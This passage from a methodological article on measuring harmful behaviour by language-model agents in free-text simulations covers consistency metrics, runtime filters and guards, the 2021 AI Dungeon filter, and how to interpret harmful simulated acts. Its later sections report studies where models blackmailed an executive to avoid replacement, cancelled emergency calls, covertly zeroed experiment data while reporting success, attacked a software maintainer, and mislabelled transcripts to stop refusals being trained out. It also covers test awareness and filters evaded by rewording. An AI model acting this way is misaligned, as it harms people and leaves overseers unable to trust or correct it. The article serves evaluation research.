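The opposite error is to score two answers as inconsistent when they recommend the same thing in different words. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, Hanna and Bojar (2021) compared pairs of correct translations of the same German sentences. In one dataset, the average BERTScore was 0.587, or an inconsistency of 0.41. This figure comes from a different embedding model, so it can't be compared directly with the threshold of 0.25, but it suggests that independently written texts can exceed 0.25 without differing in meaning. Hanna and Bojar also warn that BERTScore may be poorly suited to comparing several outputs from one system, which is how the inconsistency score uses it.

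The calibration is inconclusive because it compared each text only with an edited copy of itself, not with independently written answers that recommend the same action. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, make a related objection to research that used a similarity of 0.8 as evidence that models converge on the same ideas. Between 20% and 32% of answers with different ideas also passed that threshold, simply because they responded to the same prompt. A threshold is hard to interpret without a comparison group of answers that share a prompt but differ in their ideas.

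Averaging over pairs can also hide a rare but dangerous answer. Suppose 19 of 20 answers are identical and the remaining one orders a nuclear strike. Only 19 of the 190 pairs include the strike, so even if each of those pairs scores 1, the average is 0.10. Twenty differently worded plans for peace talks could easily score higher. A safety study should therefore also report the most unusual answers and have someone read them.

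### Grouping answers by what they imply

One alternative is to sort answers into groups with the same meaning. In mutual entailment clustering, a language model trained to recognise implications checks whether each of two texts implies the other. If both do, they belong in the same group. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, uses these groups to calculate semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

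Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. If Ruth's 20 runs fall into groups of 12, 6 and 2, H is about 0.90. Raising e to that power gives about 2.5, so her behaviour varies about as much as if she chose equally often among two or three actions.

Entailment clustering puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. It seems ideal for decisions because it ignores wording and counts a "not" as a contradiction. On one set of questions in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), it agreed with a human rater on about 80 to 89% of pairs. But it failed when Shrivastava and colleagues tried it. Nearly every answer formed its own group, because a paragraph with several recommendations almost always includes a detail that another lacks. Short requests can have the same problem. "Ruth asks the baker for 28 coins until Monday"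 implies "Ruth asks the baker for 28 coins", but the reverse isn't true, so the two requests would be in different groups.

The researchers then grouped two texts together if either one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would have grouped Ruth's two requests, but it didn't help much with the wargame, where most answers neither implied nor contradicted each other. A graded measure might work better. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which links answers by how similar they are and so can distinguish related answers from unrelated ones.

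### Coding decisions and comparing outcomes

Researchers can also sort answers into categories, as a judge does with harmful actions. This can reveal agreement hidden by differences in wording. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label 750 metaphors about time by what each compares time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, although one method of grouping texts by their vectors had found at least 22 clusters for every topic tested.

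Responses with several parts are harder to count. Some models listed several metaphors instead of giving one. With these lists included, the responses were as varied as 6.2 equally common ideas, compared with 1.9 among responses with a single metaphor. Most responses giving military advice also combine several measures. It may be better to ask separate yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it includes permission to fire and whether it includes withdrawing the destroyer, and to report how often the answer to each question changes.

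Human coders can also disagree about how to classify free-text answers. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options and propose something else, then had two experts code the 40 proposals. Both experts matched the proposal to the model's usual choice from the list in 20 cases, and only one of them did in another 8.

The response format can reverse a comparison between models. GPT-4 was the least consistent model in Shrivastava and colleagues' free-text test but among the most consistent when it ranked 19 listed actions. Consistency in ranking listed actions is therefore weak evidence of consistency in free text.

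A simulation with an adjudicator offers a third option, which is to compare what happens. Two differently worded requests that both leave Ruth with 40 coins would count as the same. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency for each task as

C = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. If Ruth pays her rent in 9 of 10 runs, C is 0.64, and if she pays in 5 of 10, it is 0. They measure the path to the outcome separately, and found that agents chose similar kinds of action across runs but varied their order. Outcomes alone would miss the difference between a Ruth who earns the money and one who gets it by fraud. They also depend on the adjudicator, which may rule differently on the same sentence.

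### Consistent harm and useful variety

None of these measures shows whether a model behaves well. If p is the share of runs in which Ruth commits fraud, a model that has her do so every time gets a perfect C of 1. Gemini was the most consistent model on Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. In the menu-based games of *AI Arms and Influence*, Claude's median peak escalation was about 850 with or without a deadline, on a scale where 725 is an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign". GPT-5.2 escalated far less without a deadline, so Claude was more predictable but hardly safer.

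Variation between runs affects how to interpret a harmful result. DeepSeek often chose nuclear options in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, but 78% of those choices came from questions where it also chose a non-nuclear option in another run. A single run might have made it seem more or less likely to choose nuclear options than it was.

How much variation is desirable depends on what the simulation is for. An adviser that recommends withdrawal in the morning and live-fire exercises in the afternoon, with no new information, is unreliable. But if a simulated town is supposed to represent people, a hundred tenants who all respond to a rent demand in the same way are unrealistic. Suppose 60% of real tenants in that position would ask for a loan, 30% would look for work and 10% would lie. A model that always chose the loan would be perfectly consistent but would represent them badly. So would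 a model that lied in 60% of runs, looked for work in 30% and asked for a loan in 10%, even though its decisions would vary as much as theirs.

A simulation of people therefore needs a human comparison, which can be hard to obtain. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of their prompts online, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they didn't use them as a baseline.

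## Monitoring and limiting actions during a run

The judges and measures described so far work on a log after the run ends. A check during the run can stop a harmful action before it has any effect, but its mistakes become part of the simulation. If a filter wrongly blocks Ruth's request for a loan, she may lose her home, and correcting the error requires a new run.

### Four points at which to check an action

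Suppose Ruth's model writes, "Ruth forges a letter from the bank that orders the baker to pay her 28 coins, and hands it to him." A designer can check this action at four points.

| Point | Information available | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Before the adjudicator reads the sentence | Ruth's words and her earlier actions | Can't show whether the plan will work or what the adjudicator will add |
| When the adjudicator computes the effect | The grounded variables, here 28 coins moving from the baker to Ruth | Can't reveal the forgery, because an honest loan moves the coins in the same way |
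| Before other agents or people read the result | The full text of the event, including the letter if the adjudicator writes it out | Comes after the coins have moved |
| When the software stores the log | The whole run, including later events | Comes too late to change the run |

A designer who checks only the agents' sentences will miss anything harmful that the adjudicator invents. Checks by ordinary code fit naturally at the second point, and Vezhnevets and colleagues call looking after the grounded variables the game master's most important responsibility. At the third point, it is usually better to remove only the dangerous detail than to hide the whole event, which would leave the baker 28 coins poorer with no memory of a letter.

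Safety toolkits for AI assistants use similar checkpoints. *guardscope* (2026) describes one such toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, which checks a model's inputs, outputs and the actions it executes. Another toolkit, Presidio, finds and removes sensitive details from the data passed to tools.

### Four kinds of check

A word filter blocks text that contains listed words. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same text, but if "forges" is on the list, it would block a blacksmith who "forges a horseshoe" and allow an agent to fake a letter from a bank if the action says "writes a letter in the bank's name".

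A trained classifier sorts text into categories it has learned from labelled examples. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested one such classifier, Llama Guard 3, which flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a test in which planted instructions try to divert an agent that uses tools, it flagged only 54% of violations and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. The paper concludes that a filter built for harmful text transfers only partly to harmful actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) suggests that this is because such a classifier assesses a command to delete everything by the surrounding text, not by whether the deletion can be undone.

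The effect of a 9% false-block rate compounds because agents act many times. If the errors were independent, an agent would get through ten harmless actions without a wrongful block only about 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰).

A language-model reviewer reads the proposed action with its context and a set of instructions. It works like a judge, but its verdict can stop the action. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared such a reviewer with its own faster permission gate on 64 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks, all done through tool calls. The agent completed 57 tasks with the reviewer and 51 with the gate, but the reviewer took 4.8 seconds per task, compared with 1.3 for the gate. The gate refused 25 actions across ten of these tasks, and the reviewer refused three. The paper doesn't call these refusals false alarms, which is sensible because an agent can propose a bad action during a harmless task.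 No attack got past either guard, but the paper says the runs don't show that either guard was the reason.

A hard-coded precondition is a requirement that program code checks before an action takes effect. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes AgentSpec, a system that lets a designer state what triggers a check, which conditions must hold and what happens if they don't. In Emergence World, an agent could vote only at the town hall, whatever it claimed about its location. Akkil and colleagues contrast this with a prompt instruction, which works only as long as the model follows it.

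### Why a precondition needs an interpreter

A precondition can reliably block a named tool because each call identifies the function and its details. A designer could prevent theft in Emergence World by disabling the theft tool, but Ruth's town has no such tool. If her model writes that she "relieves the baker of 28 coins while he sleeps", the code can't apply a rule against theft until something has identified the sentence as theft.

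A language model usually decides whether a free-text action falls under a rule, so the rule is only as reliable as the model's reading of the action. If the model recognises 90% of thefts, a rule that blocks every recognised theft will still let the other 10% through.

A designer can partly avoid this by applying the rule to changes in the ledger instead of to the wording of an action. For example, the code might move the baker's coins only if the baker's own agent has agreed to pay. Theft then fails however it is worded, even if the adjudicator misreads it. The forged letter still works, though, because the baker does agree. The tool gates in Emergence World likewise could restrict theft but not lies. This rule also makes the town useless for studying theft.

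### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that it helps a great deal to have a model review actions that the same model has proposed. They collected 328 situations in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files from a full disk without checking whether they were important. The agents acted through tool calls, and another language model made up the results, much as an adjudicator would. Nine models then took three tests based on these situations.

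| Test | Task | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether the action is risky, given a short general description | Over 98% |
| Identification | Say whether the action is risky, given the detailed record | 60.4–88.4% |
| Execution | Take over just before the risky action and avoid any risk | 4.9–25.6% |

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The correct answer in the first two tests was always "yes", so a model that calls everything risky would score 100%. The execution test used only situations where an agent had already failed, and a model passed only if it got the highest safety score. The low pass rates therefore don't mean that agents act dangerously three-quarters of the time in ordinary work.

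Tang and colleagues then added a reviewer that ran on the same model as the agent. Before each action, one call to the model restated the situation in general terms, and a second looked for risks. If the second call found any, the agent received the criticism and tried again. The average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14.0% to 69.3% across eight models. The paper calls this a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but 55.3 is the change in percentage points. The share of failed tests fell from 86.0% to 30.7%, a relative reduction of 64%.

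Adding safety guidelines to the agent's prompt achieved much of the gain without a reviewer, raising the average to 45.3%. The reviewer added another 24 points with little change in how helpful the agents were. The test included no harmless situations, so it doesn't measure how often the reviewer would stop an innocent action. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may have a smaller gap.

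A reviewer in Ruth's town would also need instructions on which harms to block. It would probably classify the forged letter as fraud, but the researcher may want to observe fraud. The reviewer can flag crimes within the story and let them through, but it should block text that could hurt someone outside the story.

### Limiting a violation instead of forbidding it

Some simulations need agents to break rules. An agent that waits for a green light while a building burns behind it is unrealistic, but the designer may not want it to start looting. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) try to limit each violation to the minimum the situation requires. Their simulation is set in a town with traffic rules. The model first chooses between "comply" and "violate", then describes the agent's next steps in free text.

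Before choosing whether to break a rule, the model gives the violation a legitimacy score ℓ from 1 to 100. The score depends on whether obeying the rule would cause real harm, whether the violation is the minimum needed, and whether a lawful alternative exists. Each agent has a threshold τ based on its personality, such as 40 for a risk-taking fashion designer and 75 for a retired teacher. If ℓ < τ, the agent must comply. Otherwise, it may break only the rule that blocks it. For instance, it may cross the street on red to escape a fire, but it must not push people aside or take a parked bicycle.

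In a simulated café fire, agents running on GPT-4o broke the relevant rules at 81% of decision points and unrelated rules at 2%. Without the threshold, violations of unrelated rules rose to 21%, and ordinary agents without any part of the system reached 31%. The instruction to break only one rule apparently stayed in place when the threshold was removed, so the instruction alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent unrelated violations.

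The threshold that Yehia and colleagues call a hard gate is a sentence in the prompt, so the model could ignore it. Code could easily enforce the threshold, because ℓ and τ are numbers. This wouldn't work for the minimum-action rule, because somebody has to interpret the free text to tell whether an agent has done more than necessary.

The experiment was also easier than it sounds, because the prompt includes worked examples of nearly the same two cases that the scenarios tested. In one example, a fire two tiles away justifies running a red light, with a score of 92. In the other, being late doesn't, with a score of 12. The results therefore show mainly that models can apply such a rule when the prompt illustrates it, and they can't show whether the agents would have looted without the rule.

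### The AI Dungeon filter of 2021

The company behind the text adventure AI Dungeon added a filter to the game's free text in a hurry. Human players type any action they like, and a language model acts as adjudicator, writing what happens next. The game opened in December 2019. According to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), some players complained that the model introduced sexual themes unprompted, and players noticed in the early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

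In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI, which supplied the game's model, showed that some players' inputs were leading the game to generate sexual stories involving children. OpenAI demanded immediate action, and Latitude, the company behind the game, switched on a filter without telling players first.

The filter flagged harmless text and missed text that it should have caught. Players told WIRED that it flagged a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that it flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and stopped a player's character from hugging her children goodbye. Players also posted examples of text it had missed. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes the first version as a blocklist, which would explain many of these mistakes.

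The dispute over privacy was at least as bitter. Latitude's staff read stories the filter had flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might read the same player's other private stories. Many of these were sexual fiction about adults, which the rules allowed. Some players told VICE they used the game as a kind of therapy. Around the same time, a security researcher revealed that a flaw had exposed players' stories to outsiders.

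Latitude later admitted in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it had rushed the filter and that automatic bans had hit some players by mistake. Other players lost their accounts over text written by the model, which sometimes produced prohibited content because its training data contained unsafe material. Researchers make the same error of attribution if they treat the adjudicator's words as an agent's.

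Latitude stopped having people read private AI Dungeon stories in August 2021. Under its later policy, according to the game's guidebook, the game generates several responses to each input. If one fails the filter, the player gets another, without any penalty or human review.

### Blocks and refusals as data

Silent replacement suits a game but can ruin a safety study. Suppose a share p of a model's actions is harmful, a filter catches a share r of those, and the software has the model try again until an action passes. If the filter never blocks harmless actions and the attempts are independent, the share of harmful actions left in the log is:

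p′ = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

With p = 10% and r = 90%, p′ is about 1.1%. A researcher who saw only the accepted actions would conclude that the model is about nine times safer than it is.

Rewriting an action can be even more misleading. WIRED reports that Latitude briefly tried a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect". In a research log, that substitution would make a violent crime look like respectful behavior.

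Blocking an action also changes what happens later in the run. If the filter stops Ruth's forged letter, the baker keeps his coins and has no reason to distrust her, and Ruth may go on to steal from somebody else. That later theft would be partly a result of the filter. To measure this effect, a researcher could save the state of the town just before the block and run several copies from there, some with the letter blocked and some with it delivered.

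Dropping runs in which the model refuses to act can also distort comparisons, because some conditions produce more refusals than others. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments with language-model agents and found that giving an agent either of two personas sharply reduced how often it refused. Suppose 100 runs with a persona produce 30 thefts and no refusals, while 100 runs without one produce 18 thefts and 40 refusals. If the refusals are dropped, the theft rate is 30% in both conditions, but if every run is counted, it is 30% with a persona and 18% without.

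The log should keep the original text of every blocked action, which check blocked it and why, what replaced it, and how many attempts the model needed. It should also distinguish a block by a check from a refusal by the model. AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* tells players that the filter opens a pop-up, whereas an apology within the story comes from the model.

### Why no filter for meaning can be perfect

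Better filters will make fewer mistakes, but there is a mathematical argument that no filter can avoid them entirely. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic rules, such as a ban on listed words, from semantic ones, such as a ban on instructions for committing a crime. Software can enforce a syntactic rule by searching for a pattern, but whether a text breaks a semantic rule depends on what the text means.

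Language models can write programs, and the meaning of a program is what it does. Let L(M) be the set of inputs that a program M accepts, and let ℙ be a set of permitted behaviours that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program M whether

L(M) ∈ ℙ

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering by meaning is undecidable in general. A program might carry out a long calculation and do something forbidden only once the calculation ends. A perfect filter would have to know whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs.

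The theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every possible program. A filter that is right about most of the text in a simulation can still prevent a lot of harm. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice, but virus scanners are still worth using. Most free-text actions aren't programs, and the text from Ruth's model usually isn't designed to evade the filter.

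A filter can also avoid misses by accepting more false alarms. A designer worried about harmful programs could reject every message that contains code, without working out what the code does. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strictest version of this approach allows only texts approved in advance, which makes the model much less useful. In a simulation, agents would then choose their actions from a fixed list instead of writing them freely.

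They mainly recommend treating the problem as one of computer security and restricting what untrusted text can reach. Akkil and colleagues cite the paper to argue that training and filtering can't guarantee safety, and that designers should also limit which actions are possible. That is good advice for an agent with access to a power station, but a researcher running a simulated town with no outside access usually doesn't need a guarantee.

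### Practical precautions

Isolating agents from real accounts and payments should come first, because it limits the damage even if every other check fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, about the company's coding agent, similarly warns against skipping permission checks outside isolated environments.

Researchers should also decide before a run what will pause it, such as a real access key in a message or several serious actions being blocked close together. Claude Code has a similar rule. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that a classifier checks every command and that the system returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Researchers should keep runs that stop early in the results, because leaving them out would remove the worst runs and make the model look safer. They should report harmful actions per agent-day.

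Having a person approve every action is slow and may not be safer. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it is plausible that people who approve hundreds of actions stop reading them carefully. Reviewers' time is better spent checking every blocked action that involves possible harm outside the story, plus random samples of the other blocked actions and of the actions that passed.

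Reviewers can leak the text they read. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* reports that a contractor posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan in May 2021. The contractor had been labelling data for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual content involving children. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, possibly because the player had typed real names and places into a story.

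A simulation with no human players carries less of this risk, but its log may still contain real names or passwords. Only a few people should have access to the raw log. Before publishing it, researchers should replace each real name, password or key with its own placeholder, used throughout, so that readers can still follow who did what. They should replace dangerous instructions with a label and a short description. Akkil and colleagues released anonymised logs together with their agents' prompts, which let others check their results.

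## What a harmful action in a simulation shows about the model

Suppose that in 6 of 20 runs, a model playing Ruth, a desperate tenant, has her forge a letter from the bank to get 28 coins from the baker. A safety researcher wants to know what this suggests about how the same model would handle a real company's accounts. The model may tend to forge documents under pressure, which would carry over to real work. It may simply have played the character well. Or the scenario may have led it to forge the letter, for example because the adjudicator turned down every honest request.

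These readings make different predictions, so further runs can help to tell them apart.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model would act this way in deployment | It also forges documents as an ordinary assistant, on varied tasks, with honest options open | It forges only as Ruth, or only in this town |
| It was playing a character | The forgery rate rises and falls with the persona | It forges just as often without a persona |
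| The scenario led it there | Forgeries stop when one detail changes, such as the baker's willingness to lend | Forgeries continue across many rewritten scenarios |

A harmful action in a simulation can have more than one explanation. If a model forges letters only after every honest request fails, the scenario is part of the explanation, but so is the model if another one accepts eviction in the same situation. Role-play can also cause real harm if the agent has a real email account.

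Some studies deliberately give the model a harmful role. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have models lead a team of up to four criminals through places such as a prison or a hospital. Each action has a few fixed fields and a free-text description. The researchers point out that a robbery in this simulation is not evidence of spontaneous criminal intent, because the prompt assigns a criminal identity and goal and states that the world is a simulation.

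They put more weight on "over-harm", meaning more force or damage than the task requires, such as violence during a theft. They consider it an intrinsic tendency of the models because they score only the text that the attacking model writes. This excludes the adjudicator's influence, but the role the model is given can still affect what it writes. Crime fiction contains a lot of unnecessary violence, so a model that plays a criminal convincingly will probably write some. A better test would give the same model a lawful job in the same building and check whether it still uses too much force.

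### The blackmail experiments of 2025

Anthropic's agentic misalignment experiments, published in June 2025, are harder to dismiss as role-play because the models played AI assistants. *Good Models, Bad Choices* describes how researchers placed 16 models in a fictional company, gave them the mission of promoting American industry, and let them read and send email. The emails revealed that the company was abandoning this mission and about to replace the model, and that the executive in charge was having an affair.

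The models wrote their emails in free text. A response counted as blackmail only if a judge model classified it as blackmail and a text search found the right address and threatening words. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison reproduces some of the results. Out of 100 samples per model, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80% each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

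In another scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could use a tool to cancel the call to the emergency services. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94% of samples, Claude Opus 4 in 65%, GPT-4.5 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic itself called this set-up "extremely contrived".

The scenario can't fully explain these results, since models in the same situation acted harmfully at rates from 0 to 94%. But it clearly affected behavior, because the models acted harmlessly, with one exception, when there was no threat to them or their goals.

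Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test. According to the passage Willison quotes, the model blackmailed far more often when it stated in its reasoning that the deployment was real. This weakens the role-play reading, because a model that was only acting should be at least as willing to write a threat when it thinks that nobody can get hurt. The result also suggests that tests may underestimate harmful behaviour.

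However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random. The model formed them while reasoning, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. For example, runs in which the model follows the story more closely may be more likely to contain both a threat and a statement that the situation is real. The model may also make that statement as part of its role, without believing it.

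A fairer test adds or removes the model's suspicion that it is being tested and changes nothing else. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several attempts, with mixed results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or deleting such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found effects that varied in both size and direction. The result for Claude Opus 4 may therefore not hold for other models.

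In 2025, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) have since described one incident in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. A volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. One incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but it makes it harder to rule out that harmful actions in simulations indicate what a model would do in deployment.

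### When a model suspects a test

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes three clues that models can use to recognise a test: a rigid format such as multiple choice, familiar benchmark questions, and a context that suggests somebody is probing a particular ability. Larger models rely more on context, so making a prompt look less like an exam will probably do less to hide a test as models grow.

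In some settings, models seem to write that they suspect a test too rarely to distort the results much. In *SayDo* (2026), where models control a robot, they did so in 19% of single-turn episodes with visible reasoning and in 6% of those where the model received feedback as it worked. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Even if it suspected a test in a fifth of all episodes, its overall rate of unsafe action would be 36%, compared with 39% if it never did.

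Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model more careful. In one of these episodes, the model reasoned that refusing might be correct, then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

The covert sabotage reported by Lynch and colleagues is also ambiguous. The agents worked through tools in a fictional AI laboratory and had ethical objections to an experiment. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and then reported that everything had gone well. It sabotaged the work covertly in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did. In 12 runs, more than for any other model, it also wrote that it might be in a test. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These rates are too close, and the samples too small, to show whether suspicion made any difference.

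Counts of how often models suspect a test also need checking. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a language model searched transcripts for signs that an agent suspected a test, and manual review found that every hit for models other than Claude was false or ambiguous. Searches of a model's reasoning can also miss suspicion, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

One way to deal with this is to measure how realistic the test is. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from records of staff using a coding agent for real work. The researchers summarise these tasks and rerun them in the test environment, alongside invented opportunities for sabotage. If a model can tell the copied tasks from the originals, something in the environment reveals that it is a test. If the model identifies only the sabotage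 tasks as tests, the problem lies in the tasks themselves. This second problem may be unavoidable, since a high-stakes job that nobody currently gives to AI is good reason to suspect a test.

None of this can make Ruth's town seem real to a model, because the prompt asks it to play an invented seamstress. Its actions there are therefore weak evidence of how it would act in deployment, however lifelike the baker is. To get stronger evidence, a researcher should have the model play an assistant, as Anthropic did, and give it records and tasks like those it would receive in deployment.

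### Three ways a scenario can push

A prompt that names the forbidden act may suggest it, as the prompts in Emergence World may have done with theft. In the server-room scenario, the prompt included the code for cancelling the emergency call and a note about its effect. Anthropic ran a control in which the model had no reason to want the executive dead, and excluded every model that cancelled the call in more than 1% of those runs. This was a good precaution because it ruled out models that would use the code merely because it was there, but it can't show whether a model with a motive would have thought of the method unaided.

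To test whether a model acted harmfully because the prompt mentioned a particular detail, a researcher should delete the mention, leave the motive in place and run the scenario again. If the plot needs the detail, as Anthropic's blackmail scenario needs the executive's affair, the researcher can hide it among a hundred dull emails and a few irrelevant secrets. Anthropic acknowledged that its prompts put the important facts close together and may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model tends to use whatever information the story provides.

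A scenario may also leave no harmless way to succeed. Aengus Lynch, the blackmail study's lead author, told Transformer, in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, that when a model planned to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line saying that he was on a plane. They kept adding such details until the harmful option was the best one left. Lynch's defence is that the model could always have accepted being replaced, which is true and makes the blackmail a real failure. But the 96% blackmail rate was measured after the researchers had removed the other options, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model would blackmail someone when those options are available.

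Lynch and colleagues later tested directly how an option to decline affects a model's behavior. Claude models had to label transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an unethical instruction. The correct label was "non-compliant", but they were told that developers would use this label to train such refusals away. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when it had only two labels to choose from, and in 16.7% when it could also decline. Most of the false labels therefore depended on the lack of an option to decline. The remainder are much better evidence about the model, particularly since the rate in the two-label version fell to 3.3% when the stated consequence was reversed. The models chose from fixed options here, but the same comparison would work with free text.

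In a free-text simulation, a character has an honest way out only if the adjudicator allows it. Before the experiment, the designer should write a few honest actions for Ruth, such as asking the landlord for another week or offering to work in the bakery, and submit each to the adjudicator 20 times. If none of them ever lets her keep her home, the simulation has no honest way out, even if the designer intended one.

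Human players can provide a similar check. Five people tried *VirtualCrime*, and for 19 of the 40 tasks, at least one of them succeeded. Tang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the tasks are achievable, but this result supports that conclusion only for those 19. Supporting the claim about over-harm would also require evidence that someone could succeed without excess force.

An adjudicator that rewards drama can have the same effect more gradually. If Ruth's honest requests lead to dull scenes, while her lies lead to exciting scenes and a bag of coins, her memory will soon fill with evidence that lying works. A designer can check for this by writing pairs of honest and dishonest actions that should be equally likely to succeed, then comparing the adjudicator's rulings. If the dishonest actions succeed more often, the designer should repeat part of the study with fixed odds.

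The AI Security Institute made a broader version of this criticism in a July 2025 report. It wrote that many studies of scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals) relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and it compared them with the ape-language research of the 1970s. Some of the researchers told Transformer that the criticism did not apply to all such studies, which the institute acknowledges in the report. Another defence is that a shocking demonstration shows what a model can do under specific circumstances, even if it doesn't show what the model usually does.

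The blackmail study needed only one convincing case to show that such behaviour was possible, but that doesn't justify using its percentages as forecasts. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, would rather ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely, and why it happens.

### No harmful act in 20 runs

A clean result should be interpreted as carefully as an alarming one. In another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, a company founder asks an agent to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none of its runs. This result doesn't establish that Sonnet would never tamper with records.

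If the true probability of tampering is p per run and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − p)²⁰. The largest p that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

If a model takes no harmful action in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 14%, or one run in seven, at 95% confidence. Lynch and colleagues use two-sided Wilson intervals, which put the upper limit at about 16%. They say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models.

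The one-sided limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of clean runs. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 clean runs. Even that may not be enough. If a company used an agent 10,000 times a day and every use resembled the test, a 1% rate would mean about 100 harmful acts a day.

Actions within one run are not independent, because they share a persona, a memory and a history of rulings. The formula assumes independence, so it can't be applied to individual actions instead of runs. Twenty runs of Ruth's town with 50 actions each give 1,000 actions, and if none is harmful, the formula would give an unjustified limit of 0.3% per action. If the baker lends Ruth the money on Monday, she has no reason to rob him on the next three days, so those three honest days are one piece of evidence. Harmful actions also cluster, since one successful lie can lead to five more, and one arson can lead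 to a week of revenge.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each run has m actions, and ρ is the correlation between two actions in the same run, then n actions are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 1,000, m = 50 and ρ = 0.2, that is about 93, which raises the limit from 0.3% to about 3%. If all the actions in a run stand or fall together (ρ = 1), the 1,000 actions are worth only 20. A log with no harmful acts can't reveal what ρ is, because nothing in it varies. The safest course is to count each run once, according to whether it contains any harmful act.

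Even independent runs measure only the scenario they repeat. Twenty runs in which a model never commits one kind of fraud give little evidence about whether it would commit another. Tang, Wang and colleagues handle this well by running each model three times on each of 40 tasks and estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, keeping all runs of a task together. This method, called a bootstrap, fails when no run contains the harmful act, because every resample then also contains none and the uncertainty appears to be zero.

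The choice of scenario can also bias the rates. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario by trying versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model may have a low rate only because nobody looked for a version that would lead it to sabotage.

### Would people act this way?

Simulations of human society need a separate standard because their purpose is to represent people. If real tenants sometimes lie, Ruth is inaccurate if she never does, even though a safety researcher might approve. This inaccuracy is likely because models tend to soften characters. A designer could write a more dishonest persona so that Ruth lies as often as real tenants do, but her lies would then no longer be evidence of what the model does by itself.

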